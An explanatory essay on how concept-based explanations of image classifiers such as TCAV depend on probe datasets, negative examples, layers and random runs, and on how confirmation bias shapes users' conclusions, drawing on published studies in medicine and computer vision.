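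A majority vote would produce a single boundary, but it might not suit the question being asked. A dietitian who wants to know whether the model follows clinical advice needs a clinical definition, even if most people would draw the line elsewhere. Publishing the examples, the negative set and the decisions on borderline cases along with the score would help more. A written definition like those from Agile Deliberation would show readers that a light drizzle of cream is acceptable but a heavy dressing is not.

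People and models can interpret even a detailed definition differently. Wang and colleagues gave two smaller Qwen models the definitions of healthy food that participants had developed with Google's Gemini. Average agreement with the participants who wrote the definitions fell from 0.58 with Gemini to 0.52 with each Qwen model.

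## How the choice of concepts and examples changes the explanation

Two people can agree on what "dog" means, choose only pictures that clearly show dogs, and still get different explanations of the same model. Their pictures also show rooms, fields, people and weather, and the software uses whatever separates each person's dog pictures from the comparison pictures.

### One model, two picture collections

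In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one model with two probe datasets and kept everything else the same. The model sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), and people had already labelled the objects in both.

The simplest method tested gives each concept a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted concept labels reproduce the model's answers as closely as possible. The concepts with the largest weights become the explanation. This method does not use the model's activations.

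| Scene | Explanation with ADE20k | Explanation with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

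Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the model recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads, and report a fault, while someone who saw the ADE20k explanation would probably be satisfied. Neither reaction would be justified, because this method only finds concepts that tend to accompany the model's answer.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the collections contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal pictures but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k tend to show the whole room.

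They found a similar effect with NetDissect, a method that names a network's individual neurons after the concepts that activate them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two collections, though the full list in the appendix has 69. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A neuron can respond to two unrelated things, but only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of the concepts they were named after.

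For TCAV, the researchers trained vectors for 32 concepts, including ceilings, boxes and rocks, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the vectors scored the picture with the concept higher 92.0 per cent of the time on average with ADE20k and 88.1 per cent with Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles. (The paper's text gives 0.078, but the 32 values it lists average 0.087.) The highest similarity was 0.267, for ceilings, and the similarity for rocks was slightly below zero.

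Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so their experiment did not measure how often a user would have reached a different conclusion. In a layer with hundreds of activations, many directions can separate the same pictures, and two of them might give similar scores, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.09, 0.996) have a cosine similarity of 0.09. If the gradient for a picture is (1, −1), its dot products with these vectors are 1 and about −0.91, so the picture would count for the concept with the first vector and against it with the second.

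The researchers advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training pictures, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They kept the scene model's features and retrained only its last layer, using the probe pictures, to reproduce the model's own answers. The retrained layer matched the model on 75.7 per cent of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7 per cent of the Pascal ones. For a bird classifier whose probe and training pictures came from the same collection, the match was 89.3 per cent. An explanation that uses only concept labels has less information than the retrained layer, so they treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model it could explain.

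The advice is easier to follow for a radiologist who can take examples from the hospital archive that supplied the training data than for someone who received a finished model and does not know what data it was trained on.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

When told that a model recognises bathrooms by their toilets, a reader will probably imagine that the network first detects a toilet and then infers a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing how well a linear classifier could learn each concept with how well the model had learned each class. They scored both using average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept or class rank above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept or class is. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

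The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for attributes such as wing colour and 65.9 per cent for the species.

They then checked whether explanations at least favour the easier concepts. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they took the five concepts that another explanation method had rated most important. In every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3, all five were harder, as shown by their lower scores: toilets 39.9, showers 18.8, countertops 12.6, bathtubs 11.1 and screen doors 9.6.

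Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained. If a model identifies bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it may well be using something else to identify bathrooms, such as tiles or the shape of the room. The explanation would then cite the bathtub because bathtubs are usually in bathrooms.

That rule may be too strict, because several weak clues can be reliable together. If a model had five independent clues to a bathroom, each correct 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be correct 84 per cent of the time. So a model could in principle recognise a bathroom from five fixtures that it detects poorly. A low score for a concept is a good reason to suspect an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

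### How a vector picks up a second concept

Entanglement can give one concept credit that belongs to another. Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that measures stripes and one that measures grass. A user collects striped pictures, mostly of animals outdoors, and their average activations are (5, 4). Random pictures average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), and scaling this to length one gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6).

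Now take a model that recognises zebras by grass alone. Only the second activation affects its zebra score, so the gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, and the conceptual sensitivity is always

S(x) = (0 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.6) = 0.6

Every zebra picture counts as positive, so "stripes" gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible, even though the model ignores stripes. The result would also pass the significance test, because every run uses the same striped pictures.

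Pictures of striped shirts and wallpaper might average (5, 1) instead, which gives the CAV (1, 0) and a sensitivity of exactly 0. In practice, chance differences between the random sets would tilt the vector slightly towards grass in some runs and away from it in others. The score would jump between 1 and 0, so the concept would correctly fail the test. The user could get the same result by keeping the outdoor pictures and choosing negatives with just as much grass, averaging (1, 4).

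Entanglement can also hide a concept that the model does use. If stripes raise the zebra score but grass lowers it more, the gradient might be (3, −5). Its dot product with the stripes vector (0.8, 0.6) is then 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, so stripes score 0.

Nicolson and colleagues ran a controlled test of this with their artificial images, in which "red" scored high for striped triangles. They also trained a comparison model on images where every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. For that model, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers, so the high score for red in the first model came from its association with triangles. In a third set of images, red and triangles always appeared together, and their vectors became nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

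Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often pointed in partly opposite directions. A shape in these images could have only one colour, so the vector for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A high score for red might therefore mean that the model responds to the absence of blue.

Photographs contain many more such associations. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied 148 kinds of object in a standard image classifier. For horses, they first trained a vector in the usual way, with 50 pictures of horses and 50 without. They then found 50 other pictures without horses that the linear classifier had wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second vector with these mistakes as the "horse" examples, so neither of its sets contained a horse.

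They then tested both vectors on new pictures, half of which showed the object. Across all 148 concepts, the ordinary vectors averaged 81 per cent accuracy, and the vectors trained without the object averaged 74 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Some of that similarity follows from the design, because the researchers selected pictures that the first vector had mistaken for the object. Even so, a vector trained on no horses can separate horses from other pictures fairly well, so good accuracy gives TCAV users only weak evidence that a vector represents the animal rather than its surroundings.

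Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images that matched the vectors as closely as possible. The images for "car" showed pieces of road and vegetation. The vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph.

### The negative set in a melanoma model

Nicolson and colleagues examined how the negative set affects a medical explanation. They used public data to recreate the setting of a skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues, and trained a network to recognise melanoma. They tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three features that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture.

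The vectors for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the researchers used random images as negative examples. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when they instead used images in which the experts had marked the feature as absent. That was still well below the 80 to 90 per cent for the corners, borders and rulers, which the researchers think were easier because they are visually simple.

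With both negative sets, irregular features raised the TCAV score for malignant lesions, as dermatologists would expect, and many results agreed across layers. A dermatologist could easily have concluded that the model assessed lesions much as she does.

The researchers also compared the vectors with one another. Regular and irregular vascular structures (patterns of visible blood vessels) are opposites, so their vectors should point in clearly different directions. With the "absent" negatives, however, the vector for regular vessels was more similar to the vector for irregular vessels than to any other. The similarity was 0.11, while all the others were zero or negative.

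Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared a negative set. Suppose one activation measures whether vessels are visible and another measures how irregular they are. Pictures with regular vessels average (3, −1), pictures with irregular vessels average (3, 1), and pictures without vessels average (0, 0). Both vectors then point mainly towards "vessels visible", and their cosine similarity is

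(3 × 3 + (−1) × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

If a model responded only to the presence of vessels, regular and irregular vessels would both score 1.0. Contrasting the two directly would instead give exact opposites, (0, −2) for one concept and (0, 2) for the other. The similarity was much lower in the real model than in this example, but still the reverse of what a dermatologist would expect.

With random negative examples, the opposites no longer resembled each other in this way, but those vectors could hardly detect the concepts. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

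The pathologists using the "fused glands" slider could see from their search results that they had chosen poor negative examples. A dermatologist who sees only TCAV scores has no search results to check, and in this case the scores agreed with her medical knowledge.

### Backgrounds, positions and noise

Even with well-chosen negative examples, a concept may nearly always appear against the same background. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested how much this matters for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. They used methods related to TCAV that mark where in a picture a concept appears, instead of judging the whole picture. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and measured how well the marked area overlapped the object.

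The background often affected the overlap considerably. Compared with an average background, the overlap was 8 per cent higher for cats indoors and 38 per cent lower for boats in engine rooms. Some results were harder to explain. For example, the overlap for street signs was 10 per cent lower on roads, where one would expect to find them.

Schwalbe and colleagues single out animals on roads as a safety concern because a developer might wrongly conclude that a driving system's network represents foxes well everywhere. Their measurements only modestly support this example. On roads, the overlap for red foxes fell by 1 or 2 per cent, depending on the method, while the overlap for horses hardly changed with one method and rose slightly with the other. The other combinations give stronger evidence of background bias.

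Vectors trained on pictures with pasted backgrounds also differed clearly from those trained on the original photographs. They performed better on unfamiliar backgrounds and almost as well on the original ones. One new background per picture was enough to be useful. If a vector still performs badly on some backgrounds after training on varied ones, the cause may be a bias in the network rather than in the user's examples.

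The position of a concept in the picture can also matter. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and made separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. Stripes on the left scored high, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

Here the researchers chose the positions deliberately and learned something about the network, but users can also restrict the position by accident. In the melanoma case, the vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top edge of the picture. Flipping some of the example pictures made the vector more accurate.

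Even ordinary image noise can change a result. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) measured how strongly stripes raise a model's zebra score. Adding random noise to the striped pictures lowered this measure from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but had little effect at three others.

### Different layers, different answers

Nicolson and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with photographs as they had over the concept "cross" in artificial images. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier could detect stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy at every layer they tested. At a layer near the end, stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, but at earlier layers the scores did not indicate that stripes mattered to those classes.

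To find out how common such disagreements are, they calculated a consistency score for each combination of concept and class. With p for the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors,

consistency = |2 × (p − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. If three of four layers agree, it is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)| = 0.5.

| Images | Average consistency | Layers evenly split | Consistency of 0.5 or less |
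|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.841 | 5.5% of cases | 23% of cases |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.868 | 2.1% of cases | 14% of cases |

The layers usually agree, but in about one in seven cases with photographs, at least a quarter of the layers contradict the rest. The ImageNet figures cover only six classes and 16 concepts, so the rate could differ for other classes or concepts.

We can expect some disagreement mathematically, because the same change in one layer can affect the next layer differently depending on the picture. Suppose the next layer replaces negative values with zero. If one picture produces an activation of 3 in the first layer, adding 1 raises it to 4, and the next layer's value also rises by 1. If another picture produces an activation of −3, adding 1 raises it to −2, and the next layer's value stays at 0.

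Nicolson and colleagues proved that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every picture only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats each time the activations move by the length of the first vector. They think a trained network is unlikely to meet this condition.

For the concept "dog", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got similar results in most layers, but in several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out from other classes. They think the vectors in those layers represented dogs poorly, even though concepts are usually easier to detect in later layers. A user who chose the layer with the highest detection accuracy could therefore get a misleading vector.

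### Variation between runs

All the differences so far come from choices that a user could in principle report. TCAV scores also vary by chance, because each run draws a new set of random pictures. The variance of the concept vector falls roughly as 1/N for N random pictures, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau found this pattern with photographs, tables, text, and models that combine images and text.

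Averaging TCAV scores over several runs works better than making the vector more stable, which does not always make the score more stable. If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.1/√25 = 0.02.

They therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures among many runs of modest size when the user wants a reliable TCAV score. When the user needs the vector itself, for example to adjust a model's behaviour, they recommend fewer runs with more pictures in each. The right numbers of runs and pictures depend on the network and the software, so no single setting suits every user.

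This largely solves the problem of chance variation between random sets, but it requires more computing. It does not correct a faulty concept set, such as the one with striped animals on grass.

### How far careful users can avoid these problems

Nicolson and colleagues write that the properties they describe "do not imply that CAVs should not be used", and that some of them are to be expected. Vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right give different scores because they represent different concepts, and users would have reason to worry if the scores were the same. A doctor and an engineer who test different concepts on the same model should also expect different scores.

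This is a good reply when users know what question they asked. The dermatologist who chose "absent" negatives thought she was asking about irregular vessels, but may have been asking about vessels of any kind. Someone explaining hockey arenas with Pascal would not think the result was about Pascal. In such cases, the user and every later reader can misunderstand a correct computation.

Users can detect some of these mistakes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training vectors at several layers, checking that related concepts are related as expected, and mapping which parts of a picture the vector depends on. The second check exposed the problem in the melanoma case, but it relied on knowing that regular and irregular vessels are opposites. A dermatologist would know this, but an engineer might not think to compare them.

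Better training methods can prevent some of the mistakes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got vectors that fitted their concepts better by giving the software an outline of the object in each example picture. Weighting every position in the picture equally also helped, and the vector for buildings then depended much less on the upper corners. Drawing outlines takes a user more time than collecting pictures, though software can do some of the drawing.

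They also found that flawed vectors can contain real information. They trained vectors for "dog" in several ways and computed TCAV scores across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time with every training method, while most other classes stayed near 50 per cent. Scores also rose for some related classes, such as monkeys and apes. A user could reasonably conclude from this pattern that the vector has something to do with dogs, whereas a single score of 0.7 for one breed would be much less convincing.

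Detecting a mistake does not always lead to a better explanation. The melanoma researchers had expert labels and 70 pictures per concept, and they knew the method well, but they still got no usable scores for any of the 12 clinical concepts. The network may not have represented those concepts in a way that a linear classifier could find, or 70 pictures may have been too few. The researchers could not tell which from their checks.

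## Do users find only what they expected?

A dermatologist would have had little reason to doubt the melanoma scores that Nicolson and colleagues judged not to be meaningful, because the scores matched what dermatologists expect.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) contrasts it with a lawyer deliberately building one side of a case. People with confirmation bias do this without noticing, sometimes even when they have no stake in the answer.

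Users who define their own concepts may find only what they expected because they test only concepts they already suspect matter, accept an expected score with less scrutiny than a surprising one, or keep changing the examples or the layer until the expected score appears. Correcting one of these habits can leave the others in place. For example, testing a longer list of concepts does not stop a user from choosing a layer that gives the expected score.

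### Testing only the concepts one suspects

People often test a rule by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) called this the positive test strategy. In the classic example, a task the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, the experimenter has a rule in mind and tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit it. Participants propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each set fits, and try to work out the rule.

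Many participants guess that the rule is "increasing by 2" and test 6, 8, 10, which fits. Any other set that increases by 2 also fits, because the actual rule is "increasing numbers". Participants can discover that their guess is too narrow only by testing a set they expect to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

A radiologist can end up in the same position with a model that grades knee X-rays. Suppose she believes the model relies only on bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, but it also relies on the hospital tag. She tests both medical signs, and both score high. Repeating those tests with better pictures will not reveal her mistake, because the model does use both signs. To find it, she would have to test something she expects to be irrelevant.

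Klayman and Ha thought positive testing often worked well and did not consider it a bias in itself. Whether it misleads people depends on how their guess relates to the truth. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing by 2" could have discovered the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, only a positive test could have revealed the mistake.

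Similarly, a sound test of bone spurs would contradict the radiologist's expectation if the model ignored them. Users can therefore do more than confirm what they believe, as when the doctor disagreed with the diabetic retinopathy model's use of aneurysms. But testing the signs on the radiologist's list can't show her that the list is incomplete.

In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues changed Wason's task slightly by telling participants that each set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying that it did or didn't fit the rule. Participants still mostly tested cases they expected to fit, but they now did so for two rules, and many more of them found the answer. By analogy, a radiologist might find it easier to list the signs of a sound model and the signs of a faulty one, and test both lists, than to try to prove herself wrong. This is only a suggestion,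 because the experiment used number puzzles.

### Models with a hidden fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, deliberately created the radiologist's problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag, and asked whether explanations would alert her.

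The researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand classifier sorted children's X-rays into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. To produce a flawed model, the researchers added a spurious signal to the training pictures of one class, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In one case, every X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty carried the tag.

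The researchers then checked that each flawed model had learned to use its signal. They took pictures without the signal that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the marked class

They called a model flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They therefore knew which models were flawed before they computed any explanations, whereas a radiologist with a finished model would not know whether it was flawed.

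For the hand X-rays, the legitimate concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age, including the wrist and three groups of finger joints. A radiologist marked these regions in the example pictures, and the researchers trained each vector 100 times. They then compared the TCAV scores of flawed and sound models.

When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed that the flawed models relied on it, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur when they tested that. When they tested only the legitimate concepts, they found no significant difference between the flawed and sound models, whichever signal the flawed model used. The scores may not have been identical, but a user looking through them would have found nothing unusual to investigate.

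This is partly because TCAV tests each concept separately, so a high score for the tag does not lower the score for the wrist. Even if a model relies heavily on a tag, a small step towards "wrist" can still raise the same class score for most pictures.

The blur result shows a different problem, because the user tested for the right concept and still got a misleadingly reassuring result. A blurred background is harder to see than a tag and may also be harder to represent as a single direction, but the experiment did not establish the cause. Automatic discovery would not have reliably solved the problem. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures they tested and worked poorly for the stripes and the blur.

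TCAV scores did not suggest that sound models relied on the spurious signals, whereas saliency maps often highlighted a tag that the model ignored. A user who thinks to test for the tag therefore has good reason to take a high TCAV score seriously and some reason to be reassured by a low one.

### How people used the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw TCAV scores, some saw saliency maps, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the model. A comparison group saw only the model's predictions.

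The table gives the median rating in each condition.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint of the scale. This counts in TCAV's favor, since no other method led warned participants to reject the model. People who had TCAV scores but no warning gave it a 3, which was significantly lower than the 4 it received from people without an explanation but closer to indecision than to rejection.

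The median rating of the sound model fell from 4 to 3 among informed people who saw TCAV explanations, but it fell by the same amount among people who saw no explanation. The warning alone could account for that drop, so it doesn't show that TCAV made informed people too suspicious of the sound model.

The warning may also have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Among participants who saw TCAV scores, the sound model's median rating was one point higher than the flawed model's, with or without the warning. Even that difference needs some caution, because participants who had the warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

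About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Fifty-one described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The medians combine everyone, so they don't show how non-experts did on their own. The researchers prepared the concepts for the dog breeds, such as floppy ears and head type, so the study tested how people respond to concept scores but not which concepts they would choose.

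### Signals that people do not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, answered the same question more hopefully. They objected that the earlier study's measures could not compare different kinds of explanation, and asked whether explanations contain any trace of a signal nobody has thought to look for.

To find out, the researchers replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell explanations of flawed models from explanations of sound ones. For each spurious signal, such as a small square in the corner of the picture, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30.

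On pictures of simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier identified the kind of model correctly from concept explanations 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it used influential training pictures instead, it was correct 80 to 89 per cent of the time. These results show that explanations can contain evidence of a fault that nobody has named.

However, the overall figures include pictures that contained the signal, and a user who doesn't know about a hospital tag may look only at X-rays without one. For pictures without the signal, the classifier's accuracy with concept explanations was between 58 and 65 per cent, which is slightly better than guessing.

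The classifier also had the advantage of learning from explanations of 140 models, each labeled as flawed or sound, whereas a radiologist has one model and no label. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that people often cannot perceive the information in the explanations. The classifier's result is a reason to develop software that looks for such traces, but it does not show that users would notice them.

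### Accepting an expected score too easily

A user who tests a wide range of concepts can still judge the results unevenly. According to Nickerson, people are more receptive to evidence for their beliefs than to evidence against them, which they are more likely to discredit or explain away. People also tend to consider how well a result fits their belief, but not how likely that result would be if the belief were false.

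One can express the missing question as a likelihood ratio. Suppose the radiologist thinks that the knee model relies on bone spurs, and the spurs get a high TCAV score. The strength of this evidence depends on

P(high score | the model uses spurs) / P(high score | the model does not use spurs)

If the radiologist's example X-rays also show narrowed joints, the vector may encode both signs, and a high score would be fairly likely even for a model that ignored spurs. Suppose the probability of a high score is 0.9 if the model uses spurs and 0.6 if it ignores them. The ratio is 1.5, so a radiologist who began with even odds should now be 60 per cent confident that the model uses spurs. If she had matched the two sets of X-rays for joint width and reduced the second probability to 0.1, the ratio would be 9, and the same score could justify 90 per cent confidence.

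Users often look for faults like this only when a score surprises them, which can bias the results even if every check is honest. For example, a user might expect a model to rely on 100 concepts when it relies on only 50 of them. Twenty of the concept sets are faulty, ten for concepts the model uses and ten for concepts it ignores, and half of each ten give high scores. The user gets 50 high scores and 50 low ones, with five errors in each group.

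She then checks the examples behind the low scores and repairs the ten faulty sets she finds. Five of those ten concepts turn out to matter. She now has 55 high scores and 45 low ones, and the only remaining errors are five incorrect high scores, which match what she expected.

### Evidence from AI advice

Researchers have studied how people respond when an AI system agrees or disagrees with them, especially in medicine. This evidence is indirect because in most of these experiments the AI gave an opinion on the case the person was assessing, such as a diagnosis, whereas a TCAV score describes the model.

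In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the same people estimated again with help from an AI model. The researchers then examined cases in which both estimates were wrong.

People gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own first estimate. In those cases, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in their final answer, compared with 0.25 for their own. When the two estimates were more than 15 percentage points apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for their own. People were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (3.87 compared with 3.24 on a five-point scale).

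The weights for close and distant estimates are not quite comparable because Rosbach and colleagues selected cases differently. Only for the close estimates did they require the person's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer to err in the same direction. This selection may explain part of the difference between the weights. Under time pressure, the link between agreement and acceptance became slightly weaker, although the researchers had expected the bias to strengthen. People's overall reliance on the AI increased.

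In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists trusted an AI's advice on triaging patients more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their own judgement.

In a doctoral thesis on cooperation between clinicians and AI, Rosenbacke (2025) uses "false confirmation" for errors in which a clinician is wrong and the AI agrees. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Agreement gives people no reason to look again, so a user with a faulty concept set may likewise not revise it if the TCAV score is what they expected.

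Another study they summarise is closer to this question because it involved explanations. Wysocki and colleagues gave participants an AI's explanations to help them decide whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the explanations to justify their initial decisions, and kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

Laypeople seem more willing to change their minds. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation and chose again. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2 per cent when it agreed.

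On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. The average fall was small because people who switched diagnoses were slightly more confident in the new one than they had been in the old one. Among those who kept their diagnosis, confidence fell by 0.36 points. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference between agreement and contradiction as confirmation bias. They also tested whether a human-like voice would strengthen the effect compared with a machine-like one, and found no significant difference.

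The high rate of switching suggests a danger other than confirmation bias. People who give up their own diagnosis nearly half the time might also defer to a TCAV score that contradicts them, even if the score is wrong. For example, a faulty vector that gave bone spurs a low score could mislead a radiologist into doubting her own judgement.

One experiment looked for confirmation bias in how people use AI explanations and found little sign of it. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. All but a comparison group then read AI-written explanations and judged again. Some saw two conflicting explanations, one based on the claim's wording and the other on who had made it and where, so they could always find support for their first answer.

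If they had used the explanations in this way, they should have kept their first answers more often than other participants and become more confident in them. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people changed their answers. Confidence rose slightly among people who saw conflicting explanations and kept their answers, but no more than in the other groups. Most people kept their first answers whatever explanation they saw, so they may have been attached to those answers, but conflicting explanations did not clearly strengthen that attachment.

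In a second experiment, participants described how they had dealt with the conflict. Some wrote that the explanations had reinforced what they already thought. Others compared the arguments, found gaps and changed their minds. One person at first favoured the better-organised explanation but was swayed by points in the other.

To test directly for confirmation bias with TCAV, researchers would give people without machine-learning training a model with a known fault and let them choose their own concepts and examples. They would then count how often participants reported that a concept influenced the model as they expected, both when it did and when it did not. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor the researchers who studied AI advice ran such a test. Their findings give good reason to expect some confirmation bias among people who define their own concepts, but no estimate of how much.

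### Trying again until the result fits

A user who gets an unwelcome score can find many sensible reasons to try again. Some of the pictures may have been blurred, the layer may have been too early in the network, or the random set may have happened to contain the concept. The second attempt is often better. The pathologist who realised that the example pictures all contained too much stroma, for instance, was right to change the search.

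The problem arises when users make changes only after unwelcome scores and stop as soon as they get the score they expected. They can do this without intending to cheat, which fits Nickerson's description of people who select evidence without realising it, although that review concerns reasoning in general. It helps to ask whether the user would have made the same change if the first score had been welcome.

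When the results for a concept differ between a model's layers, a user who tries every layer can easily find support for whichever answer they expected.

Chance provides further opportunities. With a 5 per cent threshold, a concept that has no real effect should still pass TCAV's significance test about one time in 20. If a user tests 20 independent concepts and none has any effect, the probability of at least one false finding is

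1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A user who tests 20 irrelevant concepts therefore has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears to matter. The real risk could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the test is accurate, and TCAV's test underestimates how much results vary by chance.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false finding falls to about 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues used this correction in the original TCAV experiments, but for two hypotheses, so their threshold was 0.025. Over 20 tests, that threshold would leave a 40 per cent chance of at least one false finding.

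A stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect, so someone searching for faults may miss some. A radiologist might reasonably accept a few false alarms about hospital tags and investigate each one. She should use a stricter threshold before telling a hospital that the model definitely relies on the tag.

Repeated attempts at one concept create a similar problem that is harder to notice. Testing five versions of the concept set at each of four layers also makes 20 tests. If the concept has no effect, each test has about a 2.5 per cent chance of giving the significantly high score the user hopes for. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such score would again be about 40 per cent. The attempts share a model and many pictures, so they are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower.

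If a user tests 20 concepts and publishes a chart of them all, readers can allow for the number of tests. But a user who makes 20 attempts to define "bone spur" will probably publish only one score, and readers cannot correct for the other 19 attempts unless the user has kept a record of them.

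## Do concept explanations help the people who receive them?

A radiologist who finds that a knee model relies on hospital tags will probably show the result to colleagues who neither chose the concept nor collected the examples. The explanation could help them in four ways, which studies often fail to distinguish. The colleagues may like the explanation because it is clear and uses familiar terms. They may also trust the model more, predict better what it will do with the next X-ray, or grade that X-ray more accurately.

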